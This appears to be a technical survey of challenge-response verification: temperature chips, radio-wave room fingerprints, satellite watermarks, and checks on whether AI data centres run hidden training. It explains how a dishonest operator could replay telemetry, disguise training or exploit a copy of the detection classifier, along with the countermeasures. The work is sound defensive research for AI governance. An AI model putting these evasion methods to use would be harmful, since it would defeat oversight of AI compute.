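To check a claimed temperature, the verifier uses a chip whose responses to challenges change with temperature. The verifier first brings the chip to each temperature it may need to check, sends it random challenges, and keeps a private list of the responses. When the prover later claims that the chip is at 20 °C, the verifier sends some of the challenges recorded at that temperature, and the prover applies them to the chip and returns the responses. If they match the list, the verifier accepts the claim and deletes those entries, because the prover has now seen them.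 To be ready for 1,000 proofs at any of 10 temperatures, with 50 challenges per proof, the verifier has to record 500,000 responses.

A match shows that this particular chip, but not necessarily the room, was at 20 °C at some time between the first challenge and the last response. A prover could keep the chip in a small heated box while the room freezes, which is the same trick as the candle.

Rührmair also describes proofs that use tokens made of a disordered material, which scatters laser light into a complicated pattern. If the beam passes through two tokens, the pattern depends on the distance between them, so it can reveal changes in distance as small as about one wavelength of light. This doesn't work for tokens that are meters apart. To prove that an object has changed irreversibly, the verifier records one token's responses, encloses it in a second token, and records the responses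 of the combined token. The prover first answers challenges for the combined token, then melts or dissolves the outer layer and answers challenges for the inner one. Since nobody can restore the outer layer, the second set of answers proves that the original object no longer exists.

The 2014 paper contains no experiments. *Virtual proofs of reality and their physical implementation* (Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2015) reports laboratory tests of the optical and chip-based proofs. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) applies a similar idea to a radiation detector, so that inspectors would not have to trust its electronics.

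The temperature proof fails if the chip responds the same way at two temperatures. Chatterjee, Sahoo and colleagues (2018) point out in *Trustworthy Proofs for Sensor Data using FPGA based Physically Unclonable Functions* that the original protocol doesn't rule this out. In their version, the prover's device adds a code for the measured temperature to each challenge, so the chip receives a different input for each temperature range. They tested the design on eight programmable chips at temperatures from −20 to 80 °C.

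But this version protects only against outsiders who don't have the chip. Its responses were 79 to 88 percent reliable across the temperature range, so most of them apparently don't depend on the real temperature. A dishonest owner could add the code for a false temperature and still get most responses right. An outsider who has seen enough responses could also learn to predict some of the others. Chatterjee and colleagues trained a model on 200,000 challenges and responses and estimated that the model could predict about 39 percent of the chip's four-bit responses, compared with about 6 percent for blind guessing. The verifier would therefore have to ask for many responses and allow for the chip's own errors.

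### Radio waves and movable mirrors

Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) used a whole room as a witness object in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*. Their intended application was a bunker of stored nuclear warheads. A treaty partner wants to know that nobody has removed any warheads, but the host may refuse cameras and frequent visits, and could replay old footage even if it allowed cameras.

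The test room was a steel container, 6 meters long and a little over 2 meters wide and high, holding empty steel drums. A frame inside held two antennas and 20 small aluminum mirrors, and each mirror had its own motor. Radio waves from one antenna bounced off the mirrors, drums and walls before reaching the other. A challenge is a list of 20 mirror angles. The response is the strength of the received signal at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 GHz. Each mirror has 200 positions, so there are about $10^{46}$ possible challenges. Setting one and measuring the response takes about 0.4 seconds.

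The verifier visits once to install the equipment and seal the room, and then records the responses to a secret list of random challenges. After that, the verifier works remotely, sending a challenge perhaps once a minute, and the host has to return the response within a short time. If the response is close to the recorded one, the verifier accepts it and deletes the entry. The verifier can also mix in random challenges that aren't on the list. Nobody can check the responses to these, but the host doesn't know which ones they are, so it has to answer every challenge correctly.

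The fake challenges make the scheme more practical by reducing the number of responses the verifier must record. To check one response a minute for a year, the verifier would have to record about 526,000 responses, which would take almost two and a half days. If only one challenge in ten is real, recording takes no more than six hours.

The same challenge never produces exactly the same response twice, because of measurement noise and changes in temperature and humidity. Tobisch and colleagues therefore measured the Euclidean distance between responses across the 100 frequencies. Over four weeks, responses to the same challenge were much closer together than responses to different challenges. The researchers set the detection threshold at three standard deviations above the average distance between repeats. Moving one drum by about 1 millimeter was enough to exceed the threshold. Moving it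 7.5 millimeters changed the response about as much as removing the drum from the container.

The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate. If the distances between repeats followed a normal distribution, about one honest response in 740 would exceed the threshold. A verifier who checked a response every minute would then get about two false alarms a day. To reduce them, the verifier would have to raise the threshold or wait for several mismatches in a row.

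A host who wants to remove a drum unnoticed has to produce the right responses without the original room. Recording them all would take about 15 billion years. Turning a single mirror by 44 degrees produces a detectable change, so each mirror has at least 8 distinguishable positions, and 20 mirrors have $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$, combinations, each taking 0.4 seconds to record. The host could try to duplicate the room, but the inspector can make this harder by adding objects that are difficult to copy, such as balls of crumpled aluminum foil. A full simulation of the radio waves would involve about a trillion unknowns, roughly a thousand times more than the largest such simulations at the time, and the host would have only seconds to run it.

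Machine learning is a more realistic threat. The host has the equipment and can run challenges day and night to collect training data. The researchers trained several kinds of models on up to 1.28 million responses, and a neural network predicted new responses best. They counted the system as broken once the average prediction error fell below the detection threshold. With 16 or 20 mirrors, the network's error stayed above the threshold but fell steadily as they added data. Extrapolating from this trend, they estimated that the network would break a 16-mirror system after about 3 million responses, or two weeks of measurements, and a 20-mirror system after about 11 million, or eight weeks.

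Eight weeks is short for an arms-control agreement. More mirrors would help, but the data the host needs grows only as a power of the number of mirrors. Judging from the two estimates, that power is about six, so 40 mirrors might last around eight years. This is a rough guess, and a better learning method would shorten that time. However, the researchers' definition of a break favors the attacker, because it counts predictions that are good enough on average, even though they would still fail some individual checks.

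Even if it holds up, the method shows only that the room hasn't changed since the inspector's visit, not what was in it. It also needs a room where almost nothing moves. Tobisch and colleagues mention data centers as a possible use, but technicians and spinning fans in a working data hall would probably disturb the radio waves constantly. A sealed server case is more like the steel container. *Anti Tamper Radio* (2022) applies constant radio monitoring to metal server cases. Under ideal conditions, this monitoring detected a needle 0.1 millimeters thick that reached 16 millimeters into the case.

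### Releasing the secret afterward

In all of these schemes, only the person with the secret can check the result, so everyone else has to trust the verifier. If the verifier shared the secret in advance, anyone who received it could help fake the response. Satellite navigation has the same problem on a large scale, because every receiver should be able to check the signal but none should be able to forge it. One solution is to commit to a secret and reveal it only after it is too late to use in a forgery.

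Xona Space Systems does this with Pulsar, its navigation service from satellites in low orbit. A navigation satellite keeps repeating a known code, and a receiver uses the code's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. Pulsar's code consists of 1,023 plus and minus signs and lasts one millisecond. *World's First Authenticated Satellite Pseudorange from Orbit* (Anderson, 2025) describes the watermark, in which the satellite flips 21 of the signs in each repetition and a secret determines which ones. A receiver that doesn't know the secret can still use the signal but loses about 4 percent of the amplitude.

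The receiver stores the raw signal. About two seconds later, the satellite broadcasts the secret. The receiver uses it to calculate which signs should have been flipped and compares them with its recording. An attacker can hear the secret too, but only after the receiver has recorded the signal.

The receiver also needs to know that the secret came from Xona. Pulsar uses a protocol called TESLA, which links the secrets with a one-way function $H$. This is a function that anyone can compute but nobody can feasibly reverse. The provider generates the secrets backward from the last one,

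$$K_i = H(K_{i+1}),$$

and releases them forward. A receiver that already trusts $K_i$ applies $H$ to the newly released $K_{i+1}$ and checks that the result is $K_i$. The first value, which the receiver verifies with Xona's certificate, therefore commits the company to all the later ones. If a receiver misses a secret, it can calculate it from the next one.

For the test itself, the receiver measures how well the recorded signal matches the watermarked code, separately for the 21 flipped signs and for the other 1,002. It scales both results so that a perfect match gives $+1$ and a perfect mismatch gives $-1$. A genuine signal scores about 1 on each, for a total of 2. Suppose that a forger flips $s$ of the 1,023 signs at random. The expected total is then

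$$\left(\frac{2s}{1023}-1\right)+\left(1-\frac{2s}{1023}\right)=0 .$$

Flipping more signs raises the first score and lowers the second by the same amount, so no choice of $s$ helps. The receiver averages the total over 1,000 repetitions, which take one second, and accepts the signal if the average is above 1. Even with a weak signal, this threshold is more than six standard deviations from both 0 and 2. Anderson designed the watermark so that the chance of accepting a random forgery and the chance of rejecting a genuine signal are each below $2^{-32}$, about one in 4 billion.

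Xona launched Pulsar-0, the first satellite of the Pulsar constellation, in June 2025 and broadcast the watermark from it on July 7. Anderson checked the watermark with a recording made at the company's headquarters in California. *Performance Characterization of Pulsar's Software-defined Watermark Verifier* (Anderson and Gunning, 2026) reports a later satellite pass, on May 31, 2026, in which no check failed over several minutes. Anderson and Gunning also simulated a signal that switched at random between the correct watermark and a forged one, and the receiver software identified each part correctly. Both authors work for Xona. Neither trial included an attacker who relayed the real signal.

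Delayed release stops attackers who forge a signal or replay an old one, but its main weakness is an attacker who picks up the genuine signal, watermark included, and relays it to the victim with a small delay. The receiver needs an independent clock to reject signals that are more than two seconds late, but much smaller delays are enough to cause harm. A delay of 10 microseconds makes a satellite appear 3 kilometers farther away. Anderson and Gunning acknowledge that relaying within the two seconds defeats the watermark, though they argue that doing this in the field would take large directional antennas that the authorities should notice.

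A verifier could let third parties check a plant watermark through delayed release. Before the test, the verifier would publish a hash, a short fingerprint, of the secret signal combined with a long random number, which prevents anyone from finding the signal by trial and error. The operator would hand over the readings before the verifier published the signal and random number. Anyone could then check these against the hash and repeat the correlation test. The operator could not have fitted the readings to the signal, and the verifier could not have chosen a signal afterward to make genuine readings look false. For the mirrors, the verifier would publish a separate hash for each challenge and its recorded response, and reveal only the pairs already used.

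## Applying active probing to an AI data center

Verification researchers seldom describe a data center in control engineers' terms, but its parts correspond fairly well to those of the heated room.

| Role | Heated room | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The room | The accelerators, with their power and cooling equipment |
| Actuator | The heater | The scheduler, which is the software that assigns jobs to chips, and the controls for clock speed and power limits |
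| Disturbance | Drafts | Users' changing demands |
| Sensor | The thermometer | On-chip telemetry and external meters |
| Secret | The random nudges | The timing and content of a test workload, or a random pattern of power changes |
| Possible deceiver | An intruder on the sensor's wire | The operator |

Suppose a server with eight accelerators runs steady, permitted work, and its power draw varies randomly by about 200 watts from one ten-second reading to the next. Every ten seconds, a secret signal raises or lowers the chips' clock speeds, changing the power draw by 100 watts. A correlation test would need roughly 90 readings, or 15 minutes, to distinguish live readings from a recording with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and a 1 percent chance of missing a replay. This could work well against an intruder who had taken over the monitoring software but could not see the scheduler's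 commands.

A treaty verifier has a harder problem because the operator runs the scheduler, so any test workload or change of clock speed has to go through the operator before it reaches the chips. The operator also owns identical chips and can measure exactly how they respond. As with a watermark, no test of the readings alone can detect an attacker who has both advantages.

### How the operator can answer a challenge

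The simplest response is to pause the forbidden run, do the test honestly, and send the real readings until the test ends. This is easier than in the heated room, which stays cold for a while after someone closes the window. A chip stops drawing extra power almost as soon as the work stops, although it takes longer to cool down.

Frequent tests slow down a hidden run that has to stop for each one. If each interruption delays the run by ten minutes, one surprise test a day slows it by 0.7 percent and one an hour by 17 percent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends taking power measurements either at random times or so often that lowering performance before each one would be impractical. A tight deadline also helps if the test needs all of a chip's memory. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so moving a hidden job's data out at 50 gigabytes per second would take almost three seconds.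 An operator with less time than that would have to discard the data and lose the job's progress since its last saved copy.

Continuous modulation leaves no quiet periods, so the operator has to forge the response, which is easy for power readings. The operator can run the test workload once, record the power curve, and send that curve whenever the verifier orders the same workload. If the workload changes each time, the operator can run it on one chip and copy that chip's readings onto the others. Deadlines do little to prevent forgery, because adding a known bump to a recorded curve is quick. The verifier can instead require an answer that takes real computation, as the timed puzzles for graphics processors do, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the power readings sent with it are real.

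The verifier needs to control a meter as well as the stimulus. For example, an inspector could secretly warm the cooling water by a degree and check that the reported chip temperatures rise. An operator who replays an old recording without checking the water would fail this test, but one who puts a thermometer in the pipe could add the right rise to the recording. With a trustworthy external power meter, a test works even if the operator knows about it in advance, because the operator can't alter the reading and has to physically produce the expected power draw.

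The operator may also use other hardware to answer a chip's challenges. If a data center has 1,000 declared chips and the verifier tests ten at a time, the operator could reserve ten chips to answer every challenge and use the other 990 for something else. Testing all the chips at once prevents this, unless the operator has undeclared chips.

Otherwise, the verifier needs a deadline short enough to rule out help from elsewhere. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes asking a server for random pieces of data that it should have in memory. Reading local memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. On well-tuned equipment, the difference is about ten times the timing noise. The verifier has to use its own clock, placed close to the server. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet used such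 a test to tell one server's memory from another's.

### Live readings, declared chips and complete coverage

A verifier may want to know whether the readings are live, whether they come from the declared chips, and whether they cover everything those chips do. A probe can settle one of these questions without settling the others.

If an unpredictable pattern appears on a trusted meter, the readings are live, but they don't show which chips drew the power. Undeclared chips on the same circuit could produce the same readings, and so could an electric heater switched on and off in the same pattern. To connect the readings to the declared chips, the verifier needs something tied to the hardware, such as a secret key inside each chip, a deadline that only a nearby device can meet, or a sealed server that inspectors have examined.

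Even a perfect response from the right chip doesn't show what the chip does the rest of the time. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes a detector for tampered firmware that learned the normal power curve of a device running a standard encryption task. The detector could recognize tampering that affected this task. But when the researchers added a backdoor that ran only in response to a separate command, the detector did no better than chance, because the backdoor stayed idle during the test.

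A test that uses all of a chip's resources can at least rule out other work on the chip during the test. In Cankaya's proposal, the verifier fills the memory with random data that the operator can't compress, then asks for samples of it. If the data is all there, the memory has no room for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a group of connected servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours, so this can only be an occasional check.

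For the time between tests, verification researchers propose compute accounting, in which the operator has to explain nearly all of the chips' time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives one version of the calculation:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{utilization}} .$$

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. For example, 1,000 chips that can each do $10^{15}$ operations per second provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If the operator proves that the chips did $9 \times 10^{23}$ declared operations and the verifier assumes 40 percent utilization, the declared work accounts for 625,000 chip-hours and leaves 95,000 unexplained. But if the operator's software reached 50 percent, the work took only 500,000 chip-hours, and 220,000 were free for something else. The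 verifier could close this gap by assuming a higher utilization, but then an honest operator with less efficient software couldn't account for all of its chip-hours. A test workload can measure the chips' peak speed, but not how efficiently the operator's own jobs ran.

None of this covers chips that the verifier doesn't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) treat finding such chips as a separate problem. They argue that finding them will be the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls.

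### How much on-chip telemetry reveals

Genuine readings can reveal a lot. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether nine standard readings from NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) can show that a chip is training a model. The readings cover power, temperature, memory use, processor and memory activity, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. The researchers sampled them once a second, which doesn't noticeably slow the chip or directly reveal anything about the model or its data.

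The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU types, from a laptop model to the B200, a data center chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference (the use of a trained model), and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise what the chip was doing. They computed 166 statistics from each short stretch of readings and used them as input to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

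With 30-second stretches, the classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. It was also at least 99.8 percent accurate on each GPU type when the researchers left that type out of the classifier's training data.

The false-alarm rate was 3.1 percent, which is high for continuous monitoring. A new, overlapping stretch began every 15 seconds, so a chip that never trained anything would produce about seven false alarms an hour if the errors were spread evenly. A verifier would have to judge much longer periods.

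The 98.2 percent figure includes disguised training, but the classifier had usually learned from other runs that used the same disguises. To see how it handled new ones, Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing disguises, testing them against the classifier, and retraining it on the results. They ended up with 20 families of disguises. The last column of the table shows how often the classifier recognized a family they had left out of its training data, after it had learned from others.

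| Disguise | Detection after learning only from ordinary work | Detection after learning from other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combining several methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several GPUs | 72–100% | about 100% |
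| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | – | 43–87% |

For the most difficult disguises, the evader had a copy of the previous round's classifier. One method ran the copy alongside the training and switched to other work whenever the estimated probability of training reached 30 percent. The hardest family to detect, with an average detection rate of 42.6 percent, mixed inference into the training and used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Still, if the classifier flags 43 percent of the stretches in a disguised run and 3 percent of those in honest work, a few hours of readings should usually separate the two. The exception would be an honest workload that resembles training and is repeatedly flagged.

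Large training runs may be easier to detect than these figures suggest, because communication between chips leaves traces in the readings. But the multi-GPU tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine, while frontier training uses many thousands. Rahman and Tajdari also argue that the energy use of training can't be hidden, because training takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. This is true of the actual energy use, but an operator who controls the readings can report a different number.

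The study assumes that the operator can't alter the readings on the chip or feed invented ones to the verifier. A hardware mechanism would have to prevent anyone from doing either. Rahman and Tajdari call for a tamper-resistant path from the sensors, protected monitoring software, and signed messages with nonces to prevent replay. Current chips are a weak basis for this. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers existing performance counters the weakest of three metering designs against a hostile operator, because manufacturers built them for debugging and they are accessible through the firmware.

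### Comparing the chips with an outside meter

Rahman and Tajdari also compared the chip's reported power with the power measured at the wall. They plugged a desktop computer with one RTX 5080 into a commercial smart plug and ran 49 workloads, 36 of them disguised training. This gave 13,571 pairs of readings, with a median of 78 milliseconds between the two readings in a pair.

For ordinary work, the relationship was

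$$\text{wall power} \approx 0.97 \times \text{reported GPU power} + 76 \text{ watts},$$

with a typical error of 38 watts. The slope is close to 1, so the GPU was reporting changes in its own power accurately. The rest of the computer usually added 68 to 80 watts. Under four families of disguises it added 180 to 230 watts, because they kept the computer's main processor busy. The GPU's readings don't include that power, but the smart plug measured it.

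The verifier can therefore check the GPU's reported power against the wall meter. If the GPU reports 200 watts, the meter should show about 270. One of these disguises would raise the meter reading to around 400, exceeding the expected value by more than three times the typical error. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* likewise suggests using power measurements to check other reported figures, because power is hard to falsify without physical changes.

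The comparison of reported GPU power with wall power has not been tested against an operator who lies about the GPU's readings. It should catch a replay if the recorded work drew much less power than the hidden run. If both drew about the same, the totals would agree and the check would pass. An active test could tell the two apart. The verifier would order an unexpected change in the workload and check that the reported power and the wall power changed together by the right amount.

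A single desktop is also much simpler than a data center, where a rack contains dozens of chips as well as fans, processors and network equipment. A meter on each rack is fairly easy to install, but the other equipment adds error to its readings. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, measuring single chips precisely may require modifying the server to put a device between each chip and its power supply. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports single-chip measurements on an H200.

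### What verification proposals suggest

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call power draw and other high-level chip measurements "likely spoofable". They estimate that a government could make training look like inference by running it about 20 percent slower, a slowdown it could easily tolerate. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments partly support this concern, since simple disguises fooled the first classifier, but the two researchers leave measuring the slowdown from the most effective disguises to future work.

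Scher and Thiergart propose letting an inspector read the code briefly while measuring the chips' power draw. Later readings would have to stay close to this baseline. This makes disguises harder, but it could make replay easier, because the baseline is a recording of approved work and an operator who controls the later readings can send it back. The method therefore needs a meter that the operator can't reach, or fresh variations in the work.

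*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a different trick, in which the operator speeds up a declared job so that it uses fewer chip-hours but keeps the expected physical signature, then uses the saved chip-hours for something else. The proposal leaves open whether this is practical. A power watermark wouldn't detect this, because the readings would be live and come from the right chips.

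Test signals are largely missing from this literature. Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the measures in eight proposals. Six of the proposals include challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a site, and three include rerunning declared workloads. None of their categories covers adding a secret signal to the chips' work and looking for it in the telemetry.

There also seems to be no public test of this on AI hardware. *PowerAlert* (2017) describes an integrity checker that uses a computer's power draw. The closest evidence from GPUs comes from *Bit2Watt* (2026), which studies attacks that create harmful power patterns. It found that the pattern became smoother as the measurements moved from the GPU to the rest of the server. A secret pattern would therefore have to change slowly, or the meter would have to be close to the chip.

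Another approach is to fix the evidence before choosing what to check, so the operator can't prepare for a particular challenge. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that hash all the data entering and leaving a data center. The verifier receives only the hashes. Later, the verifier picks some at random, and the operator must supply the original data to a secure facility, which checks it against the hashes and reruns the declared work.

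With 3,200 random checks, the verifier has a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however much data the center handles. This assumes that each check reliably recognizes a false record.

The same method would be less useful for telemetry. If the operator hashed each minute's power readings and sent the hash immediately, nobody could rewrite the readings later, but a recording replayed at the time would get a valid hash too. Network data is easier to check because the verifier can rerun the computation and compare the results. The hashing devices make it hard to send a hidden run's results out through the monitored cables, but they don't directly detect the run. Inspectors still have to make sure that there are no other cables and that nobody carries the results out on a disk.

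## Timed computing and memory tests on accelerators

A verifier who doesn't trust a chip's telemetry can still give the chip a problem and time the answer with an outside clock. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, tries four kinds of problem: hash puzzles, long chains of squarings, large matrix multiplications, and a test of whether a block of random data is still in the GPU's own memory. Each challenge contains a fresh random number, so an old answer is useless. The puzzles, squarings and multiplications take up computing capacity, and the block takes up memory. A GPU that is also doing hidden work has less of both, so it should answer late.

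### Hash puzzles and the acceptance rule

The verifier sends a random number and a target. The GPU has to find an input that, combined with the random number, hashes to a value below the target. Guessing is the only method, so thousands of threads guess in parallel. The verifier checks the answer by computing a single hash. Monfared and colleagues use Argon2, a hash function that needs a lot of memory, with about 1 megabyte per thread. This puts chips with little fast memory at a disadvantage.

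If the GPU makes $R$ guesses per second and each succeeds with probability $p$, the time to a solution follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/(Rp)$. A GPU that has already searched for a minute is no closer to a solution than one that has just started. One late answer is therefore weak evidence of cheating. If the average is 10 seconds, an honest GPU takes over 30 seconds on about one puzzle in twenty.

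The verifier has to judge many answers together. It first chooses $\lambda_{\min}$, the lowest acceptable number of solutions per second. In each round it sends a new puzzle, starts a timer, checks the answer, and subtracts a fixed allowance $t_0$ for network delay. After the last round it accepts the GPU if the average time $\bar{T}$ satisfies

$$\bar{T} \le \frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}} .$$

This rule is too simple for a puzzle that depends on luck. Over 20 rounds, a GPU that works at exactly the minimum rate would fail 47 percent of the time. The rule also ignores rounds with wrong answers, so an operator could send a wrong answer whenever the right one would be late. A working protocol would have to count wrong and missing answers as failures.

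An appendix to the paper gives a better test for hash puzzles. It accepts the GPU if the total time $S_n$ for $n$ puzzles satisfies

$$S_n \le \frac{\chi^2_{2n,\,1-\alpha}}{2\lambda_{\min}} + n t_0 ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate for a GPU at the minimum speed, and $\chi^2_{2n,\,1-\alpha}$ is the value that a chi-squared variable with $2n$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $\alpha$. For 20 puzzles and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, this value is 55.8. If the puzzles should take 10 seconds each, the limit is 279 seconds plus the network allowance, compared with an expected 200.

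A GPU that uses only half its capacity on the puzzles would pass this test about 7 percent of the time. Smaller diversions are much harder to detect. For a 95 percent chance of catching a GPU that diverts a tenth of its capacity, the verifier would need nearly 1,000 puzzles, or almost three hours of continuous work.

Monfared and colleagues tried the puzzles on NVIDIA's T4, a small data center card. The times for 1,000 solutions followed the expected exponential shape. The researchers then ran 300 puzzles alongside each of two language models, one using about 2 gigabytes of the card's memory and the other about 9. Both models slowed the answers, the larger one more so.

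### Delay functions and matrix products

A verifiable delay function takes a nearly fixed time, so a single late answer tells the verifier more. The GPU starts with a number $g$, squares it, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number $N$. It repeats this $T$ times to get

$$y = g^{2^T} \bmod N .$$

Each squaring needs the previous result, so adding processors doesn't shorten the chain. Anyone who knows the two prime factors of $N$ can take a shortcut, so the operator must not learn them.

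To let the verifier check the answer without repeating the work, the GPU also sends a proof. Both sides use a hash to derive a prime $\ell$ and divide $2^T$ by it, which gives a quotient $a$ and a remainder $r$. The proof is $\pi = g^a \bmod N$, and the verifier checks that

$$\pi^{\ell}\, g^{r} \equiv y \pmod N .$$

This holds because $\ell a + r = 2^T$. For example, with $N = 77$, $g = 4$ and $T = 3$, the successive squares are 16, 25 and 9, so $y = 9$. If $\ell = 3$, then $8 = 3 \times 2 + 2$, so the proof is $4^2 = 16$. Dividing $16^3 \times 4^2$ by 77 also leaves a remainder of 9. In practice, $N$ has hundreds of digits and $T$ can be around a million.

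One chain would occupy only a tiny part of a GPU, so Monfared and colleagues ran up to 256 at once on the T4. The times varied much less than for hash puzzles and grew almost in proportion to $T$. Competing language models delayed the answers here too. But the squarings run on the GPU's general-purpose cores, while more than 90 percent of the arithmetic in large language models is matrix multiplication, which runs mostly on specialized circuits called tensor cores.

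The matrix probe uses the tensor cores. The verifier sends a short seed, and both sides expand it into the same two random matrices, $A$ and $B$. The GPU multiplies them and returns the product $C$. Rusins Freivalds published a cheap way to check such a product in 1977. The verifier picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr .$$

Suppose that

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad AB = \begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&8\end{pmatrix},$$

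and the GPU returns a matrix with 9 in place of the 8. With $r = (0,1)$, the left side is $(4,8)$ and the right side is $(4,9)$, so the verifier finds the error. With $r = (1,0)$, both sides are $(4,10)$ and the error goes unnoticed. A wrong product passes each check with probability at most one half, and therefore passes $k$ independent checks with probability at most $2^{-k}$. The researchers used five checks, which puts the limit at about 3 percent. Twenty checks would reduce it to one in a million. The verifier has to pick $r$ after receiving $C$, because an operator who knew $r$ in advance could easily construct a false matrix that passes.

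The H100 tests used matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. Multiplying two of them takes about $7 \times 10^{13}$ operations, or 0.07 seconds at $10^{15}$ operations per second. The five checks take about 2,200 times fewer operations. However, the verifier needs all of $C$, which is 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and sending it over a 400-gigabit link takes longer than the multiplication.

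Monfared and colleagues turn the multiplication into a puzzle in which the GPU has to keep computing new products until the hash of one falls below a target. Tensor cores normally round their results, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences between $A(Br)$ and $Cr$. An operator could exploit this tolerance by computing only one product and changing its last digits until the hash falls below the target. The researchers suggest exact modular arithmetic to remedy rounding errors, and it would also prevent this trick. On the H100, larger language models competing for the GPU again delayed the answers more.

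### Keeping random data in the GPU's memory

The memory test checks whether the GPU has kept a large block of random data in its high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor. The verifier loads the block and later sends fresh random numbers at an unpredictable time. The GPU mixes them with the block and returns a short hash of the result. If the operator has moved the block to the server's ordinary memory to make room for something else, the data has to cross a slower connection, usually PCIe, and the hash arrives late.

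To check the digest, the verifier must do the same hashing on its own copy of the block, which it can do before sending the challenge. The researchers also record how long the GPU took, but a hostile operator could falsify that number, so the verifier should rely only on its own clock.

After each challenge, the verifier waits for a random time, uniformly distributed between 0 and 120 seconds, before sending the next. Exponentially distributed waits seem to have a practical advantage, although Monfared and colleagues see none. Suppose the operator keeps a copy of the block elsewhere, overwrites the original right after each answer, and restores it 12 seconds later. The next challenge would arrive during those 12 seconds 10 percent of the time with uniform waits, and 18 percent of the time with exponential waits that have the same one-minute average. Even with uniform waits, an operator who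 did this after every answer would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of escaping detection for an hour.

The main experiment used a 60-gigabyte block on an H100 and 550 trials. Responses took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the server's memory than when it was in the GPU's. The paper estimates this gap as

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{S}{B} ,$$

where $S$ is the size of the block and $B$ is the bandwidth of the connection. An H100's PCIe connection carries at most about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, which gives 0.94 seconds. Subtracting the time needed to read the block from the GPU's own memory reduces this by only about 0.02 seconds. Since the researchers report a gap of more than 350 milliseconds, the result doesn't contradict the estimate, but a gap close to 350 milliseconds would be little more than a third of it.

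The GPU may hash one part of the block while another is still arriving. If hashing takes 0.6 seconds even when the block is in the GPU's memory, a 0.94-second transfer would then add only 0.34 seconds. About 38 gigabytes can cross the connection in 0.6 seconds, so an operator could keep more than half of the block elsewhere without causing any delay. The hash may also read only part of the block. A verifier should therefore measure the delay with different fractions of the block removed. In one trial, a 72-billion-parameter model pushed part of the block out of the H100's memory and visibly delayed the response, but this doesn't show how small a removal the test can detect.

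The gap also depends on the hardware. NVIDIA's Grace Hopper systems connect the GPU to the server's memory at about 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, so the same formula gives only 0.13 seconds. In the slow case the researchers tested, the GPU fetched the block over the connection, but a server's main processor can read its own memory several times faster than PCIe can transfer the data. The verifier should therefore also time a response that the main processor computes without the GPU.

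### Costs and error rates

Monfared and colleagues measured the overhead of these tests over ten minutes while language models were running. The hash, squaring and matrix probes ran continuously, and all three noticeably increased power use and took up GPU memory. The hash and squaring probes also clearly slowed the language models. The memory test, with a random wait of up to two minutes between challenges, had a negligible effect on power use and speed.

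The memory test's main drawback is how much memory it occupies. A 60-gigabyte block leaves only 20 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, and a model's speed is unaffected only if the model fits in that remainder. A 72-billion-parameter model would not fit, since it needs 36 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. An operator whose models previously filled the memory would need four times as many GPUs to hold them.

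The researchers leave alarm thresholds to future work and report no false-positive or false-negative rates. Even if a threshold had classified all 550 trials correctly, the true error rate could still be around 0.5 percent. At one challenge a minute, that could mean about eight false alarms a day for each GPU.

A verifier could instead occasionally fill nearly all of the memory, as in the Cankaya proposal in the previous section. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes an engineering company's tests of this approach on H200 hardware. Sending enough random data to fill the 500 terabytes of memory and disks in a rack would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. Sending a short seed and having the machine generate the data is faster, but a dishonest operator could then discard the data and regenerate whatever the verifier asks for.

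To prevent this, Amodo Design makes each stored value a hash of its position and several other values. Recomputing a discarded value then requires recomputing a long series of others. The verifier asks for values at random positions and sets a deadline too short for this recomputation. In the test, the server's processor could compute 40.9 million hashes per second, or about 40,900 within an assumed deadline of one millisecond. Recomputing any discarded value would have taken at least 65,536 hashes. The safety margin is fairly small, since a processor 1.6 times as fast could recompute a discarded value in time.

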